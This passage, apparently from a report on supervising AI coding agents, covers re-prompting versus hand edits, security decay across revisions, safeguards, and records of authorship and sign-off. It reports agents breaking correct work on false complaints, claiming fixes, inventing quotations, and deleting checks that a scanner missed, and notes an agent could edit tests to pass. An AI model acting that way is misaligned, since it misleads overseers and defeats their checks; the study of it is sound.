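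New information about what is wrong seems to help most. In *3DCodeEdit* (2026), models edited programs that draw three-dimensional objects and could revise them for up to eight rounds. Models that could view images did better when they checked a picture of the result than when they reread their own code. GPT-6.1-sol scored 75.6 percent when told which requirements the object met, and 85.6 percent when told how it differed from each requirement. Similarly, Ana could send the agent the bill with the wrong total, the correct total and the rounding rule, instead of "the rounding is wrong".

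The information also has to be true. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when someone wrongly blames their finished work for a problem. In each task, the files contained evidence supporting the work, but the agent couldn't access the facts that would have settled the matter, so the best response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence. In one task, a teammate complained that totals were wrong and blamed the agent's change to how the program handled money. Claude Sonnet 5 doubted that the requested fix was right, while Qwen-3.5-9B, a much smaller model, reported that it had fixed the issue.

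Across 14 recent models, the agent damaged correct work in anywhere from 12.5 percent of runs (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60 percent (MiniMax-M2.7), with GPT-5.6-Sol at 48 percent. Stronger models often found the evidence supporting their work and damaged it anyway. For two of the models, a rule requiring new, checkable evidence before any reversal cut the rate from 42 to 13 percent. All the complaints in the test were false, so it doesn't show whether the rule also makes agents slower to accept true ones. If Ben has misread a contract and Ana passes on his complaint as fact, there is a real chance the agent will break a correct bill to satisfy them.

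### Debugging and fresh starts

Sometimes the complaint is true and specific, and the agent still can't fix the fault. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, measured how quickly repeated attempts stop paying off. They used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, and allowed each of 18 models one answer and five attempts to repair it. They then fitted the results to a curve:

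E(t) = E₀ × e^(−λt)

Here E(t) is the effectiveness of attempt t, E₀ is the effectiveness of the first answer, and λ is the rate of decline. For Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, λ was 0.768. Its effectiveness therefore falls to 46 percent of the starting level after one repair attempt, 22 percent after two and 10 percent after three. Most of the models lost 60 to 80 percent of their initial effectiveness within two or three attempts.

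Some decline is inevitable, because the first attempts fix the easy faults and leave the hard ones. Adnan and Kuhn tested whether the conversation history also contributed. They kept the total at six attempts but, at a point chosen from each model's curve, deleted the history and gave the model only the original problem. They tried two restart points with each of nine models. With the later restart, all nine solved more problems than they did by continuing. With the earlier one, seven did, and the other two each solved one problem fewer. Llama 3.1 8B improved most, from 72.6 to 82.3 percent.

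This is likely because a model that has committed to a wrong approach keeps patching it, whereas a blank session lets it try another. The restarts cost nothing extra, so the idea is attractive even on modest evidence. But the models are old and mostly small, and the problems are tiny compared with a billing module. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest of the 18, solved every problem within about two attempts, so there was no decline to measure. We can't tell from the experiment whether a current agent needs a restart after three attempts or after 30.

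### Security flaws that accumulate

Repeated revision can also make working code less secure. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten C and Java code samples in which neither experts nor scanning tools had found vulnerabilities. GPT-4o revised each sample ten times under four kinds of prompt, with no human review. The average number of vulnerabilities per sample rose from 2.1 in the first rounds to 6.2 in the last three.

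Requests for new features led to 158 distinct vulnerabilities, requests for efficiency to 124, vague requests to 67 and requests for better security to 38. Even the security requests introduced flaws into code that had none. The model often replaced standard encryption functions with its own, or added layers of protection that did not fit together. Only 27 percent of the security rounds made the code safer on balance, mostly in the first three rounds. In one of the efficiency sequences, the first revision removed a check on memory limits to save time.

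Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, repeated the exercise with more code and some newer models. With GPT-4o, 43.7 percent of the ten-round sequences ended with more vulnerabilities than they began with. Among the sequences that asked for better security, the figure was 28.6 percent. For three other models, they counted only serious vulnerabilities, which increased in 10.5 percent of sequences for GPT-5 Nano, 6.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2 percent for DeepSeek-V3. These figures leave out the minor flaws that the GPT-4o figure includes, so they don't show that newer models are safer. Even these models are about a year old or more, and neither study tested a current leading model.

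In Chen and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5 Nano, scanning the code after every round and rejecting any version with a new vulnerability eliminated the flaws that the scanner could recognise. But a separate AI reviewer found that hidden security problems increased in 20.8 percent of sequences with the scanner, compared with 12.5 percent without it. In one case, a user asked the model to simplify the code and it deleted the function that checks users' input. The scanner didn't flag the deletion because it looks for known insecure patterns, and a missing function doesn't match any of them.

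Chen and colleagues suggest that passing the scan led the model to attempt bigger changes, but this is doubtful because the total amount of changed code was almost the same with and without the scanner. The difference is about eight sequences out of 96, so chance may explain part of it. The safer conclusion is that a clean scan is weak evidence that the code's protections are still in place.

The researchers got much better results by listing the security-critical parts of the code and automatically rejecting any version that removed or weakened them. Hidden problems then increased in only 2.1 percent of sequences. But the system completed only 77 percent of the requested revisions, because it rolled back the ones it couldn't make safely.

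### Signs that re-prompting is failing

Ana can't see a rate of decay while she works, but she can watch for these signs:

- A fault that the agent had fixed comes back, or a test that used to pass now fails.
- The new version changes parts of the work that her request didn't mention.
- The work keeps growing although she asked only for corrections. In Shukla and colleagues' study, a 10 percent increase in complexity went with about 14 percent more vulnerabilities.
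- Two or three attempts in a row have not fixed the fault.
- The agent accepts every complaint, including contradictory ones, without pointing to any evidence.

Any of the first three is reason enough to stop and look at what has changed. Shukla and colleagues recommend at most three AI-only rounds before a person reviews the code. That limit is a sensible default, but they did not test it against others, and a company might allow only one round for code that handles passwords or payments.

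### Four safeguards

The easiest protection is for Ben to compare the new code with both the last version he approved and the version just before it. Five rounds of small changes can add up to a large one that he would miss if he compared only consecutive versions. If Ana asked for a new rounding rule and the comparison shows 300 changed lines, he can send the code back without reading them all. In the discount case, a comparison would have shown him that a function he had already checked had changed.

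The second safeguard is to freeze the finished parts. Telling the agent "don't touch the discounts" is better than nothing, but a technical lock doesn't depend on the agent following the instruction. *RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a lock for documents. It turns each request into a fixed list of permitted edits, tied to a particular version, and saves only the exact result it previewed. In 144 trials, none of the planted faults got into the saved documents. The lock doesn't check whether the permitted edits are correct, and it can't stop a change in one file from affecting how a frozen file behaves. For example, a frozen discount function can receive an amount that the new code has already rounded.

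For that reason, Ben also needs to rerun all the tests, including those for parts that nobody meant to change. He ran only the bill that had failed. Running all ten would have taken a few more seconds, and a bill with two discounts among them would have exposed the new fault. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested an automatic version of this rule in eight-turn conversations. After every turn, a program reran the tests from earlier turns, and if the new code failed one, the model tried again from the last version that had passed. The study found that this effectively preserved earlier requirements. It is likely to remain useful as agents improve, since *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) found that the best agents' failures more often came from mishandling corrections and breaking things that had worked, while weaker agents missed early requirements. The agent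 should not be able to edit these tests, because it could then make a failing test pass by changing the expected total.

When two or three attempts have failed, Ana should go back to the last approved version and open a new session, because a session that starts from the damaged file inherits the damage. Adnan and Kuhn gave their models only the original problem, but Ana can add what she has learned since: the exact rounding rule, the bill that came out wrong, and the requirement that customers keep both discounts. She should leave out the agent's failed attempts and its theories about the fault, which might lead the new session to repeat the same mistakes. If the new session still gets the bill wrong with this information, the instruction may be at fault, and Ana should check the rounding rule with finance before she asks the agent again.

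## Correcting by hand or prompting again: how to choose

Once finance has told Ana that bills round to the nearest cent, she can open the file, change the line that rounds up, and run the ten bills herself, without using the agent. This is direct correction, in which a person changes the defective part of the output, and it leaves the other 1,199 lines as they were. But it needs someone who can find the right line and knows what it should do, and it is very slow if the same fault appears in 60 places.

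### What a second look adds

The easiest way to prompt again is to ask the system to take a second look without telling it anything new. *Reflection or Re-Generation* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, July 2026), an Amazon study, tested how much such a second look helps people and language models. Both answered a question, then saw it again with an earlier answer and decided whether to keep or change that answer. The tasks were guessing the rating from 1 to 10 that went with each of 908 film reviews, picking which of four lines of reasoning led to a given answer in 709 mathematics questions, and answering 250 questions about the order of events.

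| Task | People, first and second try | Change for people | Change for the five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film ratings (squared error, lower is better) | 2.43, then 2.00 | 17.8% better | 5.1% to 29.2% worse |
| Mathematical reasoning (share correct) | 83.0%, then 88.0% | 6.0% better | 1.8% worse to 0.6% better |
| Order of events (share correct) | 38.2%, then 40.0% | 4.7% better | 3.0% worse to 2.2% better |

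People started well behind the models on the film ratings, so they had more room to improve. That doesn't explain the mathematics result, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the average person both started at about 83 percent, but the person rose to 88 while Claude fell to just under 82.

Tao and colleagues measure the value of a revision in bits. If p₁ is the share of first answers that are right and p₂ the share of second answers, the gain is

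gain = log₂(p₂ / p₁)

A model whose accuracy rises from 80% to 90% gains log₂(0.9/0.8), or about 0.17 bits. They admit that this only restates accuracy on another scale, but they use it to predict that revision without outside information cannot reduce uncertainty about the right answer. The model produced its first answer from the question, so that answer can't contain any information about the truth that the question didn't.

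This explanation doesn't account for why people improved, since they had no outside information either. Perhaps they read the question carelessly the first time and understood it better the second. Some of them also revised a stranger's answer instead of their own, and a second opinion is a kind of new information. A model might likewise benefit from another look if its first answer was hasty, so "cannot" is too strong. Still, if Ana has nothing new to tell the agent, she shouldn't expect much from asking again.

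In another test, the researchers told each model when its mathematics answer was wrong, without giving the right one. Guessing among the other three options would find the right answer a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1 found it 41 percent of the time and Claude 37 percent, GPT-4o did no better than guessing, and the other two models found it only about 17 percent of the time. Part of the benefit of feedback was that models almost never changed a correct answer after being told it was right. A failing bill with its correct total, or the text of a source that the draft misquotes, gives a system far more information than being told only that its work is right or wrong.

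The study has several limits. Four of the five main models date from 2024, although GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 also got slightly worse on the mathematics task, by 0.4 and 1.1 percentage points. The human participants were crowdworkers with no special expertise. The instructions asked everyone to agree or disagree with the earlier answer, which may provoke needless changes. More neutral wording reduced the models' losses on film ratings but didn't eliminate them. Above all, the answers were short, so revising them couldn't damage other parts of the work, as it could in Ana's 1,200-line module. The agent revising her module can also run the code and use the result, which these models couldn't do.

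### What people do in practice

In Park and colleagues' framework from September 2026, a developer who finds a fault in review either "teaches" the agent with a follow-up prompt or fixes the fault by hand. The developers observed often prompted again when they realised they had left something out of the instructions. They took over when the change was simple, when doing it themselves was faster, or when they expected more prompting to waste time. Either way, they then had to review the work again. Some developers in online discussions said they wrote the trickiest parts by hand so that they would still understand the system.

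There is some evidence that taking part in the work helps. Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Tools*, watched 19 Microsoft developers use an agent on 33 open issues, such as bugs and feature requests, in software they had contributed to before. The developers dropped four issues for outside reasons and resolved 16 of the other 29. They resolved 11 of the 14 issues where they wrote some code by hand (79 percent) and five of the 15 where they wrote none (33 percent). In most of those 14 issues, they only edited the agent's suggestions.

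The study does not show that writing code by hand doubles the chance of success. A developer is most likely to step in when the agent has nearly finished and one line is still wrong, so in some cases developers may have edited by hand because they were already close to success. The developers also judged their own success, and all of them used an agent from early 2025 for about an hour. Kumar and colleagues warn against generalising from so few issues.

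In their other comparisons, developers who split an issue into parts and checked each one succeeded 83 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for those who handed over the whole issue at once. Developers who told the agent something it couldn't find in the code or the issue description resolved 14 of 22 issues, compared with two of seven for those who didn't. Testing and debugging by hand made no visible difference. So the developers' knowledge may be what helped, and they can apply it by editing the code or by writing a good prompt.

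Even so, these developers rarely started over. They rejected the agent's changes only 10 percent of the time and usually kept refining what they had. One of them thought refining was often a bad idea and preferred to explain the task better or go back to an earlier version.

A larger study found a similar pattern among students. In *Interleaving Natural Language Prompting with Code Editing for Solving Programming Tasks*, Pădurean, Gotovos and colleagues (2026) recorded 13,305 interactions by 355 students in a beginners' Python course. The students typically prompted first, ran the result, and edited it if it failed. Most edits changed a single line, and few further messages followed, so the researchers call this "last-mile repair". Students edited in about 16 percent of their attempts at the basic problems and in 26 to 28 percent of attempts at harder ones.

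Students with higher test scores edited less, in about 10 percent of attempts at the basic problems compared with 21 percent for other students. The problems were easy enough that a good first prompt often solved them and left nothing to repair, which may explain why this seems to contradict the Microsoft result. Pădurean and colleagues did not assign students to a method, so we can't tell from their study which works better. The students also had hidden tests that checked every attempt immediately, so a bad edit wasted a few seconds, whereas at Ana's company it might cost a customer money.

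### How a hand edit goes wrong

A person who corrects the work by hand may be mistaken. Ben might misread a contract and change a total that was right. Ana might change a rounding function to fix the bills without noticing that the tax report uses it too, and break the report. A person can also remove the sign of a fault without fixing the fault. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing didn't exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases.

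A wrong edit can then mislead the agent, because the agent keeps working from the edited file. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (August 2026) measured this with SWE-Touch, a test in which nine models had to repair 200 real software faults. When an agent reached the relevant code, a program inserted a plausible but wrong edit, about seven lines long on average, with a message attributing it to the user. This could happen up to three times per task.

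The edits lowered the average success rate by 7.7 percentage points. GPT 5.5 lost only 1.3 points and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 1.8, while Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. The researchers examined runs that failed on tasks the same model had solved alone, and in 63 percent of them the user's wrong code was still in effect at the end. Unlike most of the models, Claude Opus 4.8 usually challenged the edit, but it then often replaced it with a wrong fix of its own. The two best models lost more on longer tasks, with success rates falling by 8 and 10 points on one set of 25.

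When the inserted edits agreed with the task, average success across seven models changed by only 0.1 points. The danger therefore comes from wrong edits, and agents seem able to cope with a person working in the same files. That is reassuring, since Tan and colleagues found that 59 percent of the coding sessions in a public collection contained changes by the user. But they built their wrong edits to defeat the task, so the 7.7 points measure how much damage such an edit does, not how often real users make one.

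Ana can't count on preventing the trouble by telling the agent what she changed. In a smaller comparison of four models, silent edits reduced success for all four, and adding a message didn't reliably help. She should still explain the change, but running the tests before she hands the file back is better protection. She should also stop the agent before she edits. When one developer in the Microsoft study worked on the code alongside the agent, part of the fix was duplicated.

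If the wrong rule came from the written instructions, Ana should correct those as well, or the agent may undo her fix the next time it rewrites the module.

### A rule for choosing

Suppose Ana needs two minutes to write a prompt and Ben needs 15 to review the new version, because the agent could have changed anything in it. Each attempt costs 17 minutes. If it works 70 percent of the time and they repeat it until it does, the expected cost is

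17 / 0.70 ≈ 24 minutes

If Ana fixes the line by hand, she spends ten minutes finding and changing it, and Ben spends five checking it. With a 95 percent chance of success, the expected cost is

15 / 0.95 ≈ 16 minutes

These figures are invented, and the formula assumes every attempt has the same chance of success. Later prompts often do worse, so 24 minutes is probably too low. Prompting once and switching to a hand edit if that fails would take about 22 minutes on average (17 + 0.3 × 16), which is still longer than starting by hand.

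The totals also don't show how the work is divided. With re-prompting, Ana spends about three of the 24 minutes and Ben spends 21. With the hand edit, she spends about ten and a half and he spends five. Unless somebody counts Ben's time, Ana will prefer to prompt again, even though it takes the team longer. Re-prompting becomes the faster option if Ben can review the work more quickly. If a comparison of the two versions shows that the agent changed only the rounding line, he might need five minutes instead of 15. Each attempt would then take seven minutes, and re-prompting would take about ten minutes on average.

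The answer also changes for a large fault that is easy to test. Suppose the module stores money as fractions of a dollar in 60 places and should store whole cents. At four minutes each, Ana would need four hours to change them all. If she gets each one right 99 percent of the time, she has a 45 percent chance of getting at least one wrong, since 0.99⁶⁰ is about 0.55. The agent can make all 60 changes from one prompt. Say the prompt takes five minutes to write, and running 1,000 old bills through both versions and looking into every difference takes another 25. If each attempt has only a 70 percent chance of success, re-prompting takes 30 / 0.70, or about 43 minutes, on average.

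The choice between correcting by hand and prompting again depends on the size of the defect, whether anyone can test the fix, the supervisor's abilities, and how much of the work someone must review again. For prose, testing a fix can be as simple as searching the source for a quotation.

| Defect | Somebody can test the fix | Nobody can test the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Small, and the supervisor knows what is right | Edit by hand, then run all the tests | Edit by hand, then have a second person read it |
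| Small, but the supervisor can't make the edit | Re-prompt with the failing case, then run all the tests | Give it to someone with the skill |
| Large | Re-prompt with the failing cases, then run all the tests | Split it into parts that somebody can check |

When two options look equally good, the one that leaves less to review again is usually better. Nobody has tested this rule as a whole. Its weakest part is probably the assumption that supervisors can tell whether they know the right answer. A supervisor who is unsure should look it up before correcting by hand or prompting again. People are most tempted to ignore the bottom right cell. A large change that nobody can test takes much longer to read than to request, and Ben may approve it because it looks fine.

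### Does the method change who is responsible?

If Ana types a rule that rounds every bill down, she is the author of that defect, even though the agent wrote everything around it. If she instead corrects the rounding but doesn't notice that the agent has mishandled a discount 400 lines away, she isn't the author of that fault, because changing one line doesn't make her the author of the other 1,199. Whether she is to blame for missing it depends on her task and how much she could be expected to read. If the fault was two lines below her edit, it is harder for her to say she had no chance to see it.

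Editing the work shouldn't make someone the author of all of it. That rule would be simpler, but it would give Ana a reason never to touch the code. She could send ten prompts, leave Ben to reread everything ten times, and say afterwards that she hadn't written a line. She can still contribute to a defect by prompting. In the earlier example, the agent broke the discounts while carrying out her request to fix the rounding, so her prompt was one of the causes of the new fault.

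She might also say that she corrected the work by prompting again. An American court considered something very similar in 2026. Herbert Brooks was suing the home improvement chain Lowe's over a fall in one of its Louisiana stores, and his lawyers filed a brief asking the court to keep certain evidence from the jury. On 7 April, the federal judge Jerry Edwards (2026) ruled on the request in *Herbert Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers LLC* and then turned to the brief's quotations. He had become suspicious because a decision cited in support of a rule about earlier settlements mentioned no earlier settlements, and the cited page was about sanctions.

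He found seven faulty quotations. Some did not appear in the decisions at all, while others were nearly right. One had "policy" where the decision had "purpose", and another had "tortfeasor" instead of "defendant". A lawyer reading the brief for sense would have no reason to question either, but anyone who searched the decisions for the quoted words would have found the problem. Edwards ordered two of Brooks's lawyers to explain why he should not sanction them.

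One of the two, Paul Wilkins, took full responsibility. According to the sanctions order of 18 May, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) quotes, he had used Claude to write the brief and given the draft to a law clerk, who found invented quotations in it. Wilkins asked Claude to correct the errors, but it invented more, and he filed the new version without reading it. The judge fined him $1,000 and, as AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* reports, sent him on a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice. The judge still granted part of the request.

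The clerk's review caught Claude's invented quotations, but it also made Wilkins's position worse. He could no longer say he didn't know Claude had invented anything, though the judge wrote that ignorance of the risks is no longer an excuse. He "affirmatively knew the risks" and still relied on Claude alone. A supervisor who has just learned that a system made up quotations has a specific reason to check the next ones it produces. The clerk had checked only the first draft, so the review didn't cover quotations Claude produced later.

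Wilkins's mistake was filing the second version unread. If he had prompted Claude again and then looked up every quotation, he would have found the inventions in time. Under the rule above, he should have corrected the quotations by hand, since each one was small and he or the clerk could copy the right words from a published decision. But the lawyer in Brinsa's account edited by hand, and his filing was still wrong. With either method, the correction is complete only when someone has checked that the defect is gone and that the change hasn't caused another.

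Wilkins therefore asked for a correction but never made sure that he got one. Ben did somewhat better in the discount case because he confirmed that the fault he knew about was gone. He can be criticized only for not running the other nine bills. He also had less warning than Wilkins, since nobody had told him that the agent was damaging code it had no reason to change.

Wilkins has promised that a person with a law degree will check every citation and quotation before he files a brief. To keep that promise, the check has to come after the last change, whoever makes it. If Ben approves the module at noon and Ana or the agent changes a line at one o'clock, his approval covers a version the company will no longer use. He needs to approve the new version too, which may take a minute if Ana changed one line and can show him that nothing else is different.

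## Recording who did what: disclosure, sign-off and authorship

When Ben approves the new version at one o'clock, the company has a record of his approval. If a customer complains a month later, Carla will also want to know whether Ana or the agent wrote the faulty line, and whether anyone ran the ten bills again. She can't find out either from the approval. She needs three records, which people often confuse:

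| Record | Example | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what produced the work | The agent's log, and Ana's name on the line she typed | Where each line came from | Whether the line is right |
| Who checked it, and how | Ten bills with their expected and actual totals | That a particular check ran on a particular version | Faults that this check couldn't find |
| Who accepts responsibility | Ben's approval | That Ben agreed to answer for the change | Whether he read any of it |

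TODO Group (2026), a network of companies' open-source offices, lists what an auditor or customer might ask months after a change: whether AI helped to write it, which models and instructions were involved, what checks somebody ran, and who approved it. Ben's approval records only the last of these. *Documenting AI-generated code commits* (2026) points out another use for the record of production. If one version of an agent turns out to handle rounding badly, the company can look for other changes that version made.

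### What four coding tools record

Farrag and Saber examined what providers of coding agents say about this. They collected 121 documents, 107 of them distinct, as they stood on 16 August 2026. These included documentation for GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code, descriptions of the controls that code-hosting platforms offer, and 18 policy documents from seven providers.

They then followed a change through nine events: assigning the task, approving a plan, writing the change, opening a pull request, running checks, reviewing, approving, merging and deploying. At each event they asked about five dimensions of accountability. Authority covers who may cause the event, and execution covers who caused it and under whose name. Verification covers who has to check the work and whether the software blocks it until they do. Consequence covers whom the provider's terms make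 responsible, and record covers what trace remains.

A name in a project's history can mean different things depending on the tool. GitHub lists its agent as the author of a change and the person who started the task as co-author. Claude Code adds itself as co-author of its changes by default, but users can turn that off. It can also post review replies under the human's account, with only a label in the text to show that the agent wrote them.

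Of the 18 controls in these tools that Farrag and Saber tabulated, 15 hold up the work until a check happens, but customers can leave 13 of those 15 off, switch them off or sometimes bypass them. A control also can't ensure that the person checking pays attention. By default, GitHub won't run a project's automated workflows on its agent's pull request until a person clicks a button to allow it, but the workflows then run whether or not that person has read the changes.

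The study's main finding was that none of the 36 combinations of tool and event had a documented record showing whether a user did the checking. GitHub's audit log records that somebody submitted a review, but not whether they approved the change or just commented on it, and it keeps the entry for 180 days. This gap matters less in practice because GitHub also shows approvals on each pull request's page. But that page doesn't show what the reviewer looked at either.

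The terms are no more specific. Farrag and Saber searched the 18 policy documents for words that name the nine events. Words for five of the events never appeared, and words for the other four appeared only in other senses, such as "assignment" of a contract. GitHub's terms for individuals include an express duty to review, test and validate output, but the three documents they searched that cover its volume-licence customers contain no such duty.

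When Cursor approves a low-risk change itself, the record may not show that an AI system approved it. GitHub's log can mark an action as an AI agent's, but the pages collected for this report don't establish that it does so when Cursor approves a change through a team's shared account. On 1 September, GitHub announced that customers could also let its own AI reviewer approve changes, with the feature off by default.

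Farrag and Saber made eight claims that the documentation lacked something, and readers who hadn't made those claims refuted five of them. For example, the first reading turned up nothing about whether a person must approve a merge in Claude Code, but a later reader found a page explaining that its auto mode blocks merging a pull request that no human has approved. Three claims survived, one with a significant qualification. The finding about missing checks is also a claim that something is missing. It held up when others read the pages, but Farrag and Saber didn't put it through the same formal retest, and they tell readers to consider how the other claims fared when judging it.

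The study has other limits. One person did most of the classification, though an independent coder agreed on 23 of the 25 decisions they both made. The argument about Cursor depends heavily on a single page. Most importantly, providers' documents don't show what teams do, and Farrag and Saber found no case in which a missing record harmed anyone. They cite Peralta and colleagues, who inspected 717 agent-written pull requests by hand and found no visible interaction on 5.5 percent of the merged ones and no visible reason for rejection on 33.1 percent of the rejected ones. Somebody may still have read these pull requests carefully without writing anything down.

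Even so, the finding is believable, because an approval button was not designed to record whether someone checked the work. A company that wants that record will have to create it separately.

### Rules for scientific authors

Many medical journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, and ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January. Under that section, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, authors should not list an AI system as an author or cite it as one. They should disclose which tool they used and for what purpose, and they remain responsible for the accuracy of its output. Editors and reviewers must also disclose their use of AI.

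*Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Technology*, a policy the publisher Longwoods adapted from ICMJE's, explains that AI systems can't be authors because they can't be responsible for the work's accuracy, integrity and originality, as an author must be. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, takes the same view and tells authors to disclose how they used AI tools. ICMJE's section sets no penalty for breaking these rules. ICMJE asks each journal to adopt its own policy, so the consequences depend on the journal.

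The preprint server arXiv asks authors to report significant use of text-generating AI as part of their methods. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026), a paper about AI-written code, shows how much a good disclosure can contain. Its author directed Claude to write the experiment software, run the experiments, extract and read the text of cited papers, check the numbers, and draft the English from the author's decisions and notes in Japanese. A reader who finds a wrong number knows from the disclosure that Claude both drafted the text and checked the numbers. Many people would have accepted "We used AI to improve the manuscript", though it would have told them almost nothing about which tasks the AI did.

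Farrag and Saber's own declaration covers two of the three records. Each author lists what Claude did for him, and both accept full responsibility for the result. The second author also says that Claude drafted labels for the documents and that he compared each one with the original page before adopting it.

### The Linux kernel's sign-off and its abandoned tag

Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have long added a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to certify that they have the right to submit the code. *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the kernel's documentation, allows only humans to add this line. It requires the person who signs to review all the AI-written code, make sure that it complies with the licence, and take full responsibility for the contribution. The line doesn't record how that person reviewed the code.

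Recording AI's part in the work has been harder. According to the Linux news site LWN, the debate began when the developer Sasha Levin revealed in a talk that an AI model had generated one of his patches (proposed changes), which surprised the maintainer who had accepted it. In April 2026, It's FOSS reported, the Linux kernel project adopted a rule that AI-assisted patches should carry an "Assisted-by" tag. The kernel documentation at first required the tag to name the tool and the model version. In July, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, shortened the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that model names were free advertising and gave developers little information.

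By October, Levin was proposing to remove the tag altogether. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10 percent of 18,533 recent changes carried the tag, though developers believed AI use was much more common. Some contributors didn't know about the rule, and others left the tag out deliberately.

A rule that requires a tag on AI-assisted changes can mislead people if contributors don't always follow it. Suppose AI helped with 40 of every 100 changes, but only ten have the tag. Then 30 of the 90 untagged changes are AI-assisted, and a maintainer who assumes that a person wrote every untagged change will be wrong about a third of them.

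The current documentation no longer includes the tag. According to an LWN report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch, but contributors can explain this in the cover letter, the message that accompanies a set of patches. LPAR, a critical blog, objects that when serious defects appear, it will be hard to tell whether AI-written code caused them. This worry is reasonable because a cover letter helps the person reviewing the patch but isn't part of the code's permanent history, where an investigator would look first.

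*Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, suggests that contributors disclose the tools they used, the prompts or a summary of them, the parts of the work affected, and how they tested the result. Maintainers may treat a tool-generated patch like any other, ask for extra tests or reject it outright. But in a July discussion that Stoakes (2026) quotes, the developer Vlastimil Babka said that the project couldn't enforce disclosure, because people could deny having used AI.

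Other open-source projects are divided over how to handle AI-assisted contributions. Hora and Robbes, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects. Of those policies, 78 percent allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74 percent required a human to be involved and 51 percent required disclosure.

### Full blame and partial credit

Under a rule like the kernel's, Ana would take full responsibility for 1,200 lines that the agent wrote, but she might not get much credit for them. Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2023) argue in *Generative AI Entails a Credit–Blame Asymmetry* that generative AI regularly puts people in this position. People usually earn credit for good work through skill and effort, and someone who gets good work from a single prompt has shown little of either. Blame requires neither, so Ana's carelessness is enough to make her blameworthy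 if she releases a faulty module without checking it.

US copyright law has a similar asymmetry. According to US Copyright Office guidance that LPAR quotes, people who use AI in a work may claim protection for their own contributions to it. Ana's company could therefore be responsible for every line of the module but hold copyright in only a few.

One reply is that we already treat careless work this way. A driver who looks at her phone for the whole journey gets no praise for arriving safely, but she gets the blame if she hits someone. If Ana only typed a prompt, she can't complain about getting little credit when the module works, because she could have earned more by doing more of the work.

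Another reply is that supervision is skilled work. Suppose Ana got the rounding rule from finance, worked out ten correct bills by hand and noticed that the agent had dropped a discount. She deserves credit for all of that, even though she wrote none of the code. On this view, credit and blame both depend on what she did and how well she did it, so the asymmetry between them mostly disappears.

But it disappears only if other people know what she did. The project's history includes the agent's 1,200 lines but not the phone call to finance. So the argument from asymmetry is weak as a claim about what supervisors deserve, but it describes fairly well what they are likely to get. A company can correct some of this by recording the supervisor's checks as carefully as it records the agent's code.

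### Does disclosure discourage honesty?

If disclosing AI use gets Ana less credit but doesn't reduce her blame, she has a reason to keep quiet. There is some evidence that disclosure makes a change harder to get accepted. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, far fewer reviewers said they would accept tidied code without further explanation if AI had written it, although they didn't reject AI-written changes for that reason alone. These answers were about imagined cases, and reviewers may behave differently with real changes.

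The kernel's experience shows that some people hide their use of AI, but not that they do so because they fear losing trust. Some may have forgotten the tag, or may have agreed with Brauner that it was an advertisement. The contributors who left it out on purpose are also the least likely to explain why.

Trusting the code a little less can be useful if it makes reviewers check it, which is the label's purpose. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a laboratory study of 28 developers, who could not reliably recognise machine-written code. When the researchers told them a machine had written the code, the developers searched and verified more, and got better at repairing it. The study used short fragments of code, so the effect might wear off for someone who sees the same label on every change. Disclosure does harm when reviewers hold it against Ana and leave the code unchecked.

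Rules may also encourage openness. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which projects that adopted explicit AI policies had more disclosure and richer discussion in reviews. That is only a correlation, and projects that care about disclosure are probably more likely to write a policy.

Ana's company could make it easier to be honest about AI use by logging it automatically for every change, so that nobody has to admit to it. It could also ask contributors what they used the AI to do, rather than whether they used it. In the discussion that Stoakes quotes, the developer Jori Koolstra suggested that this is what matters. A note such as "The agent wrote the discount function and I wrote its tests" helps Ben decide where to look, while the label "AI-assisted" doesn't, especially once it applies to nearly everything.

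### Signed records of origin

Software can collect much of this record without relying on anyone's memory. Engineers call a record of where something came from its provenance. According to Farrag and Saber, *On Automated and Explainable Provenance of AI-Generated Code* (Velasco et al., 2026) treats provenance as a traceability problem, where the aim is to connect a piece of generated code with its origin.

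*Tracybot* (2026) presents a tool that does this line by line. It runs in the background while a developer uses an agent, and the developer can later click on an AI-written line to see the prompt behind it, the model that responded, and the other lines that changed with it. If Carla had clicked on the rounding line, she could have learned that Ana's prompt never mentioned rounding. But the tool attributes all other lines to a human, so code that Ana pasted in from a chatbot in her browser would presumably count as hers.

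Companies should record who or what did each part of the work as it happens, because this is hard to reconstruct later. *Agent or Human?* (2026) compared changes made by five AI agents with changes made by humans in the same projects, after removing the signatures that identified the agents. The agents' changes differed from the humans' mainly in the length of the message describing the change, and anyone can edit that message.

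Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a more formal record. Both work at JFrog, a company that sells software for managing releases. Their system would work in four steps:

1. It logs each session with the agent, including the prompts, the tools the agent used and its replies.
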